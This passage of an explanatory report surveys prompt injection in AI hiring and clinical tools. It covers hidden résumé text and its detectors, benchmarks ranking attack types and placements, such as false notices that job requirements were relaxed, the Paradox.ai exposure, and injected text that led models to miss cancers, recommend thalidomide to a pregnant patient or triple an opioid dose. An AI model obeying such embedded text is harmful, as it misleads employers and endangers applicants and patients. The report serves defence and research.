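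The main detector works in two steps. Ordinary code first looks for text that a person could not see, such as letters smaller than four points, letters that nearly match the background, and passages that leave almost no visible mark on the page. About 2% of résumés contain such text. GPT-5 then classifies only the suspicious passages, according to whether somebody hid them to influence screening. Many are accidental, such as fragments of a watermark left by a file converter.

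A second detector gives a vision model the page images and the extracted text and asks it which text is missing from the images. By the researchers' estimate, 93% of its flags were right, against 86% for the first detector. But it cost 134 times as much to run, so they used the first one for the full count. On a test set of 10,000 résumés, two general-purpose detectors of prompt injection missed at least 93% of the injected résumés. A third caught 87% but flagged so many clean ones that fewer than 1% of its flags were right.

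The main detector flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1%. Zhang and colleagues call this a conservative lower bound, but their checks suggest the true number could be lower or higher. If 14% of the flags are wrong, the number falls to about 1,750, or 0.9%. The researchers also read 100 résumés that both detectors had cleared and found no injections. The detectors could still have missed injections in up to about 3% of cleared résumés, which would make the true total several times higher.

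The share of résumés with injections fell between 2024 and late 2025. In the employers' systems, it stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, jumped to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. In the matching product, it fell from about 1.5% in mid-2024 to 1.0% in late 2025, but the estimated number of such résumés kept rising because total applications grew faster than the share fell.

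*Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026) reports a sevenfold rise in hidden résumé hacks between July 2024 and November 2025. This apparently refers to the number of résumés containing hacks, since their share of all résumés fell over those months. If so, the product was handling roughly ten times as many résumés by the end of the period, and that growth explains the whole increase.

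No explicit instruction appeared in 90.5% of the flagged résumés in the matching product and 95.7% of those in the employers' systems. Hidden lists of skills were the most common type of flagged content. By these figures, about 140 of the nearly 197,000 résumés, or one in 1,400, contained an explicit instruction to a model. Most of what the study counts as prompt injection is keyword hiding, which applicants were already using in 2019 to fool simple search software.

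The study did not test whether any of the manipulation worked. The résumé data did not include hiring outcomes, and the researchers chose not to try attacks on live systems, which could have harmed real applicants.

#### Why other estimates are higher

Published figures for how often applicants try to trick AI résumé screening range from 1% to 41%. The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025) reports that ManpowerGroup, the largest staffing firm in the United States, finds hidden text in about 100,000 résumés a year, roughly 10% of those it scans with AI. Greenhouse, which sells hiring software, put the share of résumés containing a trick at 1%. But *Trust is at an all-time low for both job seekers and recruiters* (Paoli, 2025) describes a Greenhouse survey in which 41% of US job seekers said they had used hidden text to get past AI filters.

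| Source of the figure | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| hireEZ, 2019–2025 | Résumés with hidden text that a model judged to be deliberate | 1% |
| Greenhouse, first half of 2025 | Résumés that contained a trick | 1% |
| ManpowerGroup, 2025 | Résumés with hidden text, among those scanned with AI | 10% |
| Greenhouse survey, 2025 | US job seekers who say they have used hidden text | 41% |

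ManpowerGroup's figure covers all hidden text, whereas Zhang and colleagues excluded passages that looked accidental. The exclusion roughly halved their count, so it explains only part of the tenfold difference between the two figures. Max Leaming of ManpowerGroup told Dodds that the 10% applied to a new AI system and that the share across all of the firm's résumés was probably in single digits.

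The 41% is a share of people, not résumés. It would be consistent with hidden text in 1% of résumés if those people had used it in about one application in 40. But applicants tend to reuse a résumé, so that rate seems low. Some respondents may instead have thought the question included ordinary tailoring to keywords.

### What a flag proves

When few résumés contain injections, even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a detector catches 95% of injections and wrongly flags 2% of clean résumés, and an employer runs it on 200,000 résumés, of which 1% contain an injection. It catches 1,900 of the 2,000 injected résumés, but it also flags 3,960 of the 198,000 clean ones. Only 32% of the 5,860 flagged résumés contain an injection.

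An employer that automatically rejected every flagged résumé would therefore turn away about two innocent applicants for each injection it caught. With ManpowerGroup's prevalence figure of 10%, the same detector would be right about 84% of the résumés it flagged.

The hireEZ detector does much better than this hypothetical one. On the 62,029 résumés that both detectors processed, it wrongly flagged about 110, or 0.2% of the clean ones. Because it raised so few false alarms, 86% of its flags were right even though injections were rare.

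Even a correct flag doesn't show who hid the text. Tianlong Chen, one of the researchers, told Kingery that some applicants may have used templates without knowing they contained hidden text. Leaming also suspects recruiters and résumé services of adding it, since they may profit when an application succeeds. Some recruiters still reject anyone whose résumé contains hidden text, but it would be fairer to delete that text and judge the rest of the résumé.

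### When self-praise works

Success stories are hard to interpret because people for whom the trick seemed to work are more likely to tell reporters about it. One graduate told The Star that she got one interview from about 60 applications, then six from about 30 after adding hidden prompts. Leaming and other experts told Dodds that modern systems catch nearly all such attempts, though Leaming's company sells recruitment services.

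Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, tested the effect directly. They had GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 rank ten invented applicants for an IT support job. They then added one sentence to a résumé. It listed no new qualifications, and either praised the candidate or told the model to rate the candidate above everyone else. In some pools all ten applicants had five years' experience, while in others half had ten. The table shows how many places a résumé gained, on average, when it was the only one with the added sentence.

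| Applicant | DeepSeek-V3.2, praise | DeepSeek-V3.2, instruction | GPT-4o-mini, praise | GPT-4o-mini, instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of ten equals | 4.2 | 4.1 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| More experienced, in a mixed pool | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Less experienced, in a mixed pool | 3.0 | 6.5 | 0.0 | 2.6 |

Ten equal applicants start at an average rank of 5.5, so the largest possible average gain is 4.5 places. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the gain came close to that limit, and one sentence of praise put most candidates at or near the top. GPT-4o-mini mostly ignored praise but often followed the instruction.

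Baxi and colleagues conclude that a less experienced applicant can "occasionally" overtake a more experienced one. Judging by their numbers, though, this was the usual result for instructions to DeepSeek-V3.2. Five applicants out of ten can't have an average rank worse than 8, so a gain of 6.5 places brought the less experienced ones to 1.5 or better on average. They must usually have beaten at least four of the five applicants with twice their experience.

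Both models are now old, and the experiment covered only one job and two short sentences. The pools also differed only in years of experience, which made the candidates easier to confuse than real applicants. The results are therefore better evidence of when the trick works than of how much it would help an applicant today.

#### The arms race

The benefit shrank as more applicants used the trick. With DeepSeek-V3.2 and equal candidates, few résumés gained any places once about eight of the ten contained the added text.

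Much of the decline follows from arithmetic. Suppose a model ranks everyone who adds the text above everyone who does not. If *k* of ten equal applicants add it, they share the top *k* places. On average, each of them ranks (10 − *k*)/2 places higher than if nobody had added it, and each honest applicant ranks *k*/2 places lower.

| Applicants who add the text | Average gain for each of them | Average loss for each honest applicant |
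|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 places | 0.5 places |
| 5 | 2.5 places | 2.5 places |
| 9 | 0.5 places | 4.5 places |
| 10 | 0 | No honest applicants left |

Applicants still have a reason to add the text when the gain is smaller. If five of an honest applicant's rivals add it, he can expect to rank eighth. If he adds it too, he joins a group of six at the top and can expect a rank of 3.5. In this simple model, the improvement is 4.5 places however many rivals have already added the text. But once all ten applicants have added it, the ranking is the same as if none had.

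Real models seem less predictable. When eight of ten applicants added the text, about two-thirds of those eight should still have moved up according to the arithmetic, but hardly any did. Perhaps the models discount a phrase that appears in almost every résumé. This would give the last honest applicants less reason to add the text, but at a prevalence of 1%, it is still far too rare for this to affect most of them.

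Honest applicants who are similar to the cheats lose most, because a small advantage is enough to put the cheats ahead of them. Employers lose too, because they pay for detection and may still interview weaker candidates. Greenhouse's chief executive, Daniel Chait, told Paoli that hiring is in an "AI doom loop", with applicants using AI to send more applications while employers use AI to filter them. He also said that AI-written applications have become hard to tell apart. If so, real applicant pools may be moving closer to the conditions in which Baxi and colleagues found added text most effective.

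### Which hidden text works best?

*AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (Mu, Liu and colleagues, December 2025) presents a benchmark that compares several kinds of attack, using 150 pairs of LinkedIn profiles and job postings. Each model rated each candidate as no match, a potential match or a strong match, and an attack succeeded if it raised the rating.

The researchers tried four types of hidden text: an instruction to rate the candidate highly, a list of keywords from the job posting, an invented job, and a notice that the employer had relaxed its requirements. The table shows the success rates for five of the 12 model configurations.

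| Model | Instruction | Keywords | Invented job | Relaxed requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 39% | 14% | 29% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8% | 8% | 19% | 51% |
| GPT-4o mini | 13% | 7% | 40% | 98% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning | 21% | 9% | 17% | 38% |
| GPT-5 mini, minimal reasoning | 92% | 94% | 97% | 96% |

False notices about the job were usually the most effective attacks. They change the standard that the model applies to the candidate's record without changing the record itself.

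Keywords were the weakest attack in 10 of the 12 configurations, although applicants use hidden skills most in practice. Applicants may be using a poor method, or they may be aiming at older software that matches keywords without a language model. The benchmark tested only language models, so it can't show which explanation is right.

GPT-5 mini was fooled about 95% of the time with minimal reasoning and 21% of the time with high reasoning. An employer that turns reasoning down to save money on thousands of résumés may therefore make the system much easier to manipulate.

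The most vulnerable position in the résumé varied by model. Mu and colleagues placed the attack text at the start or end of the "About" section, in fields such as the name or current job title, or at the end of the résumé. Attacks worked best in the fields in six configurations and at the end of the résumé in four. A filter that checks only the main text would miss attacks in the fields.

#### What the defences cost honest applicants

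Mu and colleagues tested two defences. The first added a line to the model's instructions telling it to reject anyone who tried to cheat. The second trained a model on general conversations containing stray instructions, so that it learned to point them out instead of following them. The success rates below are averages over the four positions.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Honest candidates accepted |
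|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 46% |
| Added line | 32% | 34% |
| Training | 27% | 36% |
| Both | 16% | 27% |

The two defences together stopped more than half of the successful attacks, but they cut the acceptance rate for honest candidates by 42%. Some of the rejected candidates may have been poor matches. The added line had almost no effect on false notices about the job, which succeeded 81% of the time with or without it.

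It is hard to tell which rejections were mistakes, because people also disagree about candidates. Three reviewers with hiring experience assessed 61 of the pairs, and all three gave the same rating to only 20. They unanimously rejected 19 candidates. The models accepted 5% of these without an attack and 42% with one, which suggests that hidden text can get clearly unsuitable candidates accepted, though the sample is small.

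The models' decisions also differed before any attack. On the same 463 pairs, a small DeepSeek model accepted 80% of candidates and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 20%. For many applicants, the employer's choice of model would have affected the outcome more than hidden text.

Newer evidence suggests that the weakness persists. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) reports a November audit of four models, three of which often obeyed instructions in résumés when the employer had added no protection. The audit also covered forged administrator messages that asked the model to shortlist a candidate. Combining access rules based on each user's role with marks identifying each request's source worked best. With both in place, three of the four models obeyed every authorised request, and GPT-OSS-120B refused every unauthorised or forged one.

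### An advantage without hidden text

An applicant can also benefit from how a résumé is written, without hiding or falsifying anything. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) found that language models tend to prefer summaries they wrote themselves. The study used 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI became common. Models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 wrote a new opening summary for each résumé, using only the information in the rest of it. Each model then chose between its own summary and the original.

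Five of the larger models strongly preferred their own summaries. After the researchers adjusted for quality, the bias ranged from 67% to 82%, where zero would mean no preference. Three of these models tended to choose their own summary even when human readers thought the original was better. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, candidates who wrote their summaries with the same model the employer used were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates who wrote theirs themselves.

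Part of this may be a general preference for machine-written prose. GPT-4o chose DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own more often than not. Llama 3.3 70B showed no clear preference in such comparisons, while DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own summaries. An applicant may therefore benefit from using a popular model even without knowing which one the employer uses.

The main experiment probably overstates the effect on a full application, because the models saw only the two summaries. The models also all date from 2024 or earlier. The bias was fairly easy to reduce. Telling a model to ignore who had written the text, or combining its vote with those of smaller models that had weaker preferences, cut it by 17 to 63%. As with the five voters judging a bid, voting helps because the models don't all make the same error.

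Three in four US job seekers polish their résumés with AI, according to Paoli. This is hardly an attack, but it means that the employer's ranking partly measures the applicant's choice of writing tool. In September, Chen and Xiao (2026) found a broader version of this problem in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*. The decisions of open models shifted when the wording, layout and extraction quality of résumés varied but the evidence of competence stayed the same. An honest applicant can therefore lose a place because the parsing software handled the file badly.

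### Impostors and intruders in the interview stage

Automated interviews give applicants another way to feed text to a model. They are now common, according to Greenhouse's *63% of Job Seekers Have Faced an AI Interview*. Some systems split the interview among several agents. *CoMAI* (2026), for example, describes specialised agents under a central controller, with several layers of protection against prompt injection in candidates' answers.

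Automated interviews can work well when applicants are honest. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) describes a field trial in which a firm randomly assigned 53,660 applications to a human or an AI interviewer, while human recruiters made the final decision. The AI interviews led to more job offers, more people starting work and better short-term retention. These results do not measure how well the interviews resist manipulation.

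An impostor can pass the interview without manipulating the model. If a skilled stand-in answers the questions, the transcript is accurate and the score may be fair, but it belongs to the wrong person. A filter for malicious text will not detect this, because the answers contain none. The damage can also go beyond a bad hire, because a new employee usually receives an email account and access to internal systems, which is delegated authority in the sense used above.

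Surveys give only a rough idea of how often this happens, because they record people's answers rather than confirmed cases of impersonation. In Greenhouse's *An AI Trust Crisis*, 36% of US job seekers said they had used AI to alter their appearance, voice or background in a video interview. Most of them wanted to look more professional, and the question also covers harmless changes such as a tidy virtual background. UNLEASH's *Greenhouse* puts deepfakes, which imitate a real or invented person's face or voice, at 18% among the fraud tactics reported in the United States. In *An AI Trust Crisis*, 39% of US hiring managers said they were holding more interviews in person.

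#### The Paradox.ai exposure

Someone who breaks into a hiring vendor's systems can reach far more people than any single applicant can. Paradox.ai makes a hiring chatbot called Olivia, which 90% of McDonald's franchisees use to collect applicants' details and give them personality tests. In *Would you like an IDOR with that?*, security researchers Carroll and Curry (2025) explain that they logged in to an old test account with "123456" as both username and password, then changed a number in a request to the server and received another applicant's data. They told the company on 30 June 2025 that they could read its records.

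Judging by the numbering, more than 64 million records were within reach. The records Carroll and Curry saw included names, contact details, application status and a token for logging in to the chatbot as the applicant. An intruder might have used such a token to answer on an applicant's behalf, for example to sabotage a rival. Carroll and Curry do not report trying this.

Paradox's *Responsible Security Update* (2025) describes a smaller incident. The company says that the records were chat interactions, not job applications, and that most did not belong to an identifiable candidate. It also says that the researchers downloaded seven records, five of which contained personal information, and that nobody else had used the account since 2019. Paradox's account is compatible with Carroll and Curry's, which describes what an intruder could have taken, not what the two researchers took.

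Paradox also emphasised that the flaw affected only one client, but a second incident showed that others were at risk too. Krebs on Security (2025) found that malware on a Paradox developer's device had stolen hundreds of passwords in June 2025. The developer had at one point used the same seven-digit password for the accounts of several large clients, including Lockheed Martin and Pepsi. Paradox replied that few of the stolen passwords still worked and that it had required a stronger login process since 2020. However, the stolen data included the developer's login details for that process.

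Neither incident is known to have changed a hiring decision, but both show that an employer's pipeline can depend on the habits of someone at another company. Carroll and Curry also tried prompt injection on Olivia, but the chatbot seemed to accept only preset responses. They gained access through an ordinary password and a badly protected server instead.

### What human review and the law require

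The usual advice is to keep a person involved. *AI Prompt Injections*, July 2026 guidance for employers from the law firm Mintz, calls meaningful human review the most important safeguard. It also recommends checking files for hidden text, asking vendors how they defend against it, limiting what AI tools can access, and keeping records in case someone challenges a decision.

A reviewer who only approves the top of a ranked list adds little protection. The reviewer needs to see the extracted text beside the page, because the page alone doesn't show hidden text. Reviewing some rejected applicants is just as important, because a successful attack harms people who never reach the shortlist. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* cites two studies in which applicants viewed an employer more favorably when a manager reviewed AI rejections. The studies did not measure whether the managers corrected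 any mistakes.

Outside hiring, Mintz describes a Brazilian court that fined two lawyers for putting invisible instructions to the court's AI system in a petition. Employers' main legal duties concern how they use automated decisions. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, adopted in 2016, restricts significant decisions that rely solely on automated processing. Where it allows them, it generally gives people a right to human intervention. The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes recruitment systems as high-risk and requires protection against outsiders who try to alter their outputs, although the European Commission proposed in 2025 to delay those rules.

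New York City's Local Law 144, in force since 2023, requires employers to notify candidates about certain automated hiring tools and to have each tool audited for bias every year. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. A tool that follows every instruction hidden in an application could still pass if applicants in all groups hid such instructions equally often.

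## How can a corrupted input change a later diagnosis?

Doctors, like hiring managers, often work from material that software has already condensed. A model may summarise the patient's record, describe a scan or turn a chat with the patient into a note. A clinician or another model then uses the result to make a diagnosis. The diagnosis therefore depends on every earlier step and on everyone who supplied text or images.

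Suppose a hospital imports a referral letter for a patient with chest pain, and someone has added a sentence in which a team of specialists attributes the pain to acid reflux. A summarising model condenses 60 pages of notes into one and keeps the sentence. A diagnostic model reads that page and ranks reflux first. The doctor sees reflux in both the summary and the ranking, each in the hospital's own format, and they look like two opinions even though both come from the added sentence.

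In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) tested the first part of this path in November, without an attacker, on records from 300 hospital admissions. One model edited an existing note to add a possible diagnosis that the record did not support. A second model then read all the notes and summarised the hospital stay. It also summarised a control version of the notes, in which the first model had reworded the same passage without adding the diagnosis. The researchers counted a case only if the diagnosis appeared in the first summary and not in the second.

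The main model tested, Gemma 4 26B, repeated the added diagnosis in 25% of cases when that diagnosis often accompanies the patient's main condition, and in 16% when it rarely does. Rates for five other models ranged from 3% to 31%. The models nearly always passed the diagnosis on as a possibility rather than a fact, and standard quality scores did not reflect the change. A clinician who reviewed 24 cases judged that the record did not support the added diagnosis in 14 of them. Seven of those 14 diagnoses reached the summary, and the clinician thought five of the seven were likely to lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment.

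An attacker would choose a sentence for its effect, so it might remain in a summary more often than these mild additions did. The summary may also go back into the record. *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries* describes an early clinic rollout in which 18% of clinicians used AI summaries in their own documentation. If such a summary contained the false statement, the next model to read the record would find it in a clinician's note.

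### Who could have placed the passage?

Much of a patient's record comes from outside the hospital. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber et al., 2025) points out that external radiologists often supply scans on unprotected discs. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu et al., 2026) adds imported notes and external documents as possible carriers of corrupted input.

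| Input | Who could alter it before a model reads it |
|---|---|
| Imported letter or note | The outside clinic, an intruder in its systems, or a hospital insider |
| Scan | The imaging provider, or anyone with access to the disc or server that carries it |
| Video of an operation | An intruder between the camera system and the model |
| Patient's message | The patient, someone who shares the account, or the maker of a malicious browser extension |
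| Medical document found by a search tool | The document's publisher, or the supplier of the tool |

The security company Mindgard tested what a patient could do to Doctronic, a medical chatbot already in use. When a user asks to see a physician, the chatbot writes a summary of the conversation and sends it to the physician before the appointment, according to Mindgard's *Doctronic is Now Accepting New Patients (and Unsafe Instructions)*. Mindgard says in Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026) that it used fake regulatory updates to get the chatbot to triple the standard dose of the opioid OxyContin.

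Doctronic replied that it excludes controlled substances from all its programmes, regardless of what a conversation or note contains, and that a licensed physician reviews prescriptions nationwide. The exception is a pilot in Utah, where the system can renew certain medicines without a doctor's direct approval. Mindgard tested the public chatbot, not the Utah version, which has additional eligibility rules. The test therefore shows that a patient could corrupt a summary sent to a doctor, but not that anyone obtained a dangerous prescription.

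### Attacks on single models

Most of the numerical evidence comes from simulations with general-purpose models. Clusmann and colleagues used images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers, including liver scans, photographs of melanomas and microscope slides. They asked four models to describe each image and inserted an instruction to report a healthy organ. They placed this instruction in the request, in the image itself or in the image before it.

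Without an attack, the models missed between 17% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and 41% (Reka Core) of the lesions. With an attack, they missed between 57% and 92%. GPT-4o's miss rate rose the most, from 22% to 89%. Faint or tiny text that a person would probably overlook worked about as well as large text on GPT-4o and Reka Core, but faint text worked much less well on the two Claude models.

Every image contained a cancer, so the experiment could not show whether an attack can also create false alarms. Even without an attack, the models missed at least one in six obvious cancers, so a hospital would have had little reason to rely on them.

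In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) tested treatment recommendations from GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku between January and October 2025. They wrote 12 patient scenarios and ran each one on every model three times with an attack and three times without. The attack altered the patient's third message, as a compromised plug-in might, sometimes by adding an invented study or guideline. The models gave the unsafe recommendation in 102 of 108 attacked dialogues (94.4%), compared with 4 of 108 without an attack. In 69% of the attacked dialogues, the unsafe advice persisted two turns later.

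These are small, cheap models, and three runs of the same scenario are not three independent tests. Lee and colleagues also tried a stronger attack on larger models, in which malicious code in the patient's browser altered the first message. The attack got GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient in all five attempts on each model, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in four of five. Five successes in five attempts are compatible with a true rate as low as about 50%, which would still be far too high for this drug.

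*Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, July 2026) tested models on 100 short video clips instead of still images. The eight kinds of task included detecting bleeding, finding a needle and recognising the stage of an operation. The researchers put false statements in the request or displayed them on the video. The table shows average accuracy over all tasks.

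| Model | No attack | False text in the request | On-screen text at the start | On-screen text throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 45% | 71% | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74% | 26% | 61% | 22% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 70% | 21% | 39% | 16% |
| o4-mini-high | 65% | 21% | 44% | 24% |

The attacks on bleeding detection made models miss real bleeding and report bleeding that was absent. A false message that there was no bleeding cut Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy on clips with bleeding from 100% to 42%. The opposite message cut its accuracy on clips without bleeding from 70% to 3%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell less, from 100% to 77% on clips with bleeding and from 90% to 67% on clips without. Text that resembled ordinary device information was usually less effective than a conspicuous label, but it misled o4-mini-high just as often.

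The researchers also asked the models to assess the blood's colour, flow, source and quantity before giving a verdict. The attacks made these answers worse too, so the researchers conclude that the false text disrupts the models' perception. But the models may instead have adopted the false verdict first and fitted their descriptions to it. We can't tell from their written reasoning which explanation is right. Written reasoning also did not reliably help the models resist the attacks. It raised Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy under attack from 42% to 67% but lowered o4-mini-high's from 50% to 37%.

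### Do several agents do better than one?

Developers of medical multi-agent systems hope that agents with different roles will correct one another. In *The Model Knows Better*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) tested two such systems in October. MDAgents gives an easy case to a single agent and a harder one to a team. In MedAgents, specialist agents discuss every case until they agree. In both systems, all the agents read the same record, so one misleading passage reaches them all.

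The main test used 591 questions from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam. For each question, the researchers chose a wrong answer at random and added one passage supporting it to the end of the record. They tried eight kinds of passage. Two were instructions to give that answer, and six were attempts to persuade the model, for instance with an invented study or a supposed expert consensus.

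Their main measure is the targeted attack success rate:

(cases right without the attack that change to the attacker's answer) / (cases right without the attack)

MDAgents running on Qwen3.8-27B answered 89.3% of the questions correctly without an attack, or about 528. The average attack changed about 141 of these (26.8%) to the attacker's answer. This rate excludes questions that the system would have got wrong anyway and those where the attack led to a different wrong answer. It therefore measures how well an attacker can steer a decision, but it can understate the total damage.

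| System and model | No defence | PromptArmor, the best older defence on average | New defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, Qwen3.8-27B | 28.7% | 14.3% | 4.1% |
| MDAgents, Qwen3.8-27B | 26.8% | 15.0% | 3.7% |
| MedAgents, Qwen3.8-27B | 21.7% | 9.9% | 4.2% |
| One agent, Llama 3.3 70B | 52.2% | 17.7% | 5.6% |
| MDAgents, Llama 3.3 70B | 60.9% | 23.9% | 7.4% |

The discussion in MedAgents seems to have helped a little, while MDAgents did about as well as a single agent on Qwen and worse on Llama. The comparison is imperfect because MDAgents handles some cases with only one agent. But the single-agent results show that most of this weakness comes from the model and would remain without discussion between agents.

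Voting can't correct an error that most of the team shares, as with the five voters who relied on one credit report. When MDAgents ran on Llama, most of the team agreed on a wrong answer in about a fifth of cases without an attack and in almost two-thirds with one.

The models in these experiments are somewhat closer to what a hospital might install than commercial chatbots are. Goh and colleagues note that privacy rules often require hospitals to run models locally, which is possible with Qwen and Llama. Sakib and colleagues also tested MedGemma-27B, a model with additional medical training, on 100 cases. The attacks succeeded 54% of the time in MDAgents and 45% in MedAgents, so medical training did not prevent them. However, all the cases came from exam questions, which are much shorter and tidier than real medical records.

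#### Checking opinions against findings

Older defences mostly look for instructions, and a persuasive medical note contains none. A note that claimed expert agreement succeeded in 31% of cases on Qwen and 44% on Llama against whichever older defence stopped it most often. Yet the same models could usually reject such passages when asked to check them. Sakib and colleagues took cases in which the system had followed the added passage and asked the same model to compare it with the patient's findings, and the model rejected it 84 to 89% of the time. Their defence makes this check a separate step.

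In one example, a newborn exposed to HIV needs preventive treatment, but MDAgents follows a false note that experts recommend only reassurance. The defence then reviews the record in three stages.

A small model, the *labeler*, marks each sentence as an observation, such as a symptom or test result, or as an interpretation, such as a diagnosis or recommendation. It labels the false note an interpretation. The *screener* determines whether any interpretation supports the system's decision. If none does, the decision stands. Here the false note supports it, so the record goes to the *checker*, which compares every interpretation with the observations and with its own medical knowledge. The checker doesn't receive the system's decision. It keeps a true statement that the mother's viral load puts the baby at high risk and rejects the false note. MDAgents decides again without that note and recommends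 the treatment.

The defence cut the success rate to between 4% and 7% on MedQA and changed accuracy on clean records by less than half a percentage point. The labeler classed the false passage as an interpretation 97% of the time, the screener sent 96% of the affected records to the checker, and the checker rejected the passage 87% of the time. If each rate applies to the cases the previous stage passed on, the chain catches about 81% of the attacks that would have succeeded, and most of the rest reach the checker but are not rejected.

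The defence helped less in a test with free-text answers and unsafe advice in retrieved documents, where it reduced the rate of harmful answers by MDAgents on Qwen from 26.5% to 14.1%. An attacker who could see each answer and rewrite the passage up to five times still succeeded in 27 to 35% of cases, compared with 54 to 84% without the defence.

The defence also discards some good advice. When Sakib and colleagues added a true expert note to the MedQA cases, the accuracy of MDAgents on Qwen rose from 89% to 98%, but with the defence it was only 93%. On a harder set of questions, a true note raised accuracy from 37% to 83%, and the defence cut it to 52%. The checker keeps only what it can confirm, so it tends to remove a specialist's opinion when the system needs one.

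The checker also cannot detect a false finding. If an attacker changes a laboratory value instead of adding an opinion, the checker will treat the false value as evidence and may remove true interpretations that conflict with it. The hospital would have to check the value against the laboratory's record.

The checks cost about $2 per 1,000 of these short records. The labeler reads every sentence separately, so a real record with hundreds of pages would cost more.

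### Suggestions during a consultation

An attacker who can't alter the record might try to influence the consultation. In *Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions*, Liu, Mehta and colleagues (2026) simulated this in September, using GPT-4.1 for every agent. A doctor agent questioned a patient agent, ordered tests and could consult a specialist agent. Another agent stood in for a human adviser and suggested an area of medicine for the doctor agent to consider, sometimes with a reason.

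The suggestions came at "fault points", turns where the doctor agent's stated diagnosis changed sharply. In the main comparison, the doctor agent was right 50% of the time without a suggestion, 56% with a correct one and 60% with a correct one that gave a reason. Wrong suggestions reduced accuracy to 48%. If this comparison used 50 cases, as a related test did, that drop is one case.

The harm was larger in 25 cases that had fault points with both the patient and the specialist. A wrong suggestion during the patient interview cut accuracy from 60% to 32%, or seven more wrong diagnoses. Correct suggestions in both phases raised accuracy to 76%. The study's abstract omits this result and reports a harm of no more than 6%.

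The abstract's other main figure, a gain of up to 40%, seems to depend on a baseline of 19%. Liu, Mehta and colleagues compare that baseline with results from 25 cases, but no whole number of cases out of 25 gives 19%. The baseline probably comes from another part of the study, which used 21 cases, since four out of 21 is 19%. Even wrong suggestions appear to help when compared with that baseline. The comparison within the 25 cases that share a 60% baseline is better evidence, though the sample is still small.

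Wrong suggestions led the doctor agent to order more tests and disagree more often with the specialist agent. A hospital might use such disagreement as a warning sign. Correct suggestions sometimes made the doctor agent settle on a diagnosis early and skip the specialist, so a trusted adviser who is usually right may weaken the check that would catch the adviser's mistakes.

### Would a clinician catch the error?

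In several experiments, researchers have deliberately given clinicians wrong AI advice, which is close to what an attacker would do. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers put serious errors into the advice on three of the cases.

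About 70% of the physicians consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician. Physicians who received error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning. Those whose advice contained errors in three of their six cases scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If their scores on the other three cases were unaffected, the drop on the cases with errors was about 28 points.

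Wrong AI suggestions can mislead even experienced radiologists, though less often than inexperienced ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* discusses a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, so they could earn trust, as the hostile agent did during the warm-up questions in the group discussions. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. A real system would probably make fewer errors, which could make radiologists trust it more.

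A low editing rate is poor evidence that a summary is accurate. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* describes a pilot with 100 admissions at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system. Junior doctors edited AI-written summaries less than those by physicians, although senior doctors found more errors in the AI versions.

In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who didn't. This suggests that physicians don't simply copy the chatbot in ordinary practice. But the comparison tested for a general shift across many notes, so it would probably have missed one corrupted case.

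Whether a clinician catches an error also depends on the kind of error. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* collected 147 comments from ten physicians who used AI summaries. One summary had changed a patient's "moderate" narrowing of a heart valve to "severe", which a physician could catch by opening the original note. But the comments mentioned missing information more often than invented facts, and a physician wouldn't know to look for missing information without already suspecting an omission. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check, and that explanations don't reliably prevent this.

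Warnings can help. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that was wrong in three of six cases. Half the physicians also saw a general figure for the model's accuracy and a green, amber or red signal for each case, and this half scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other.

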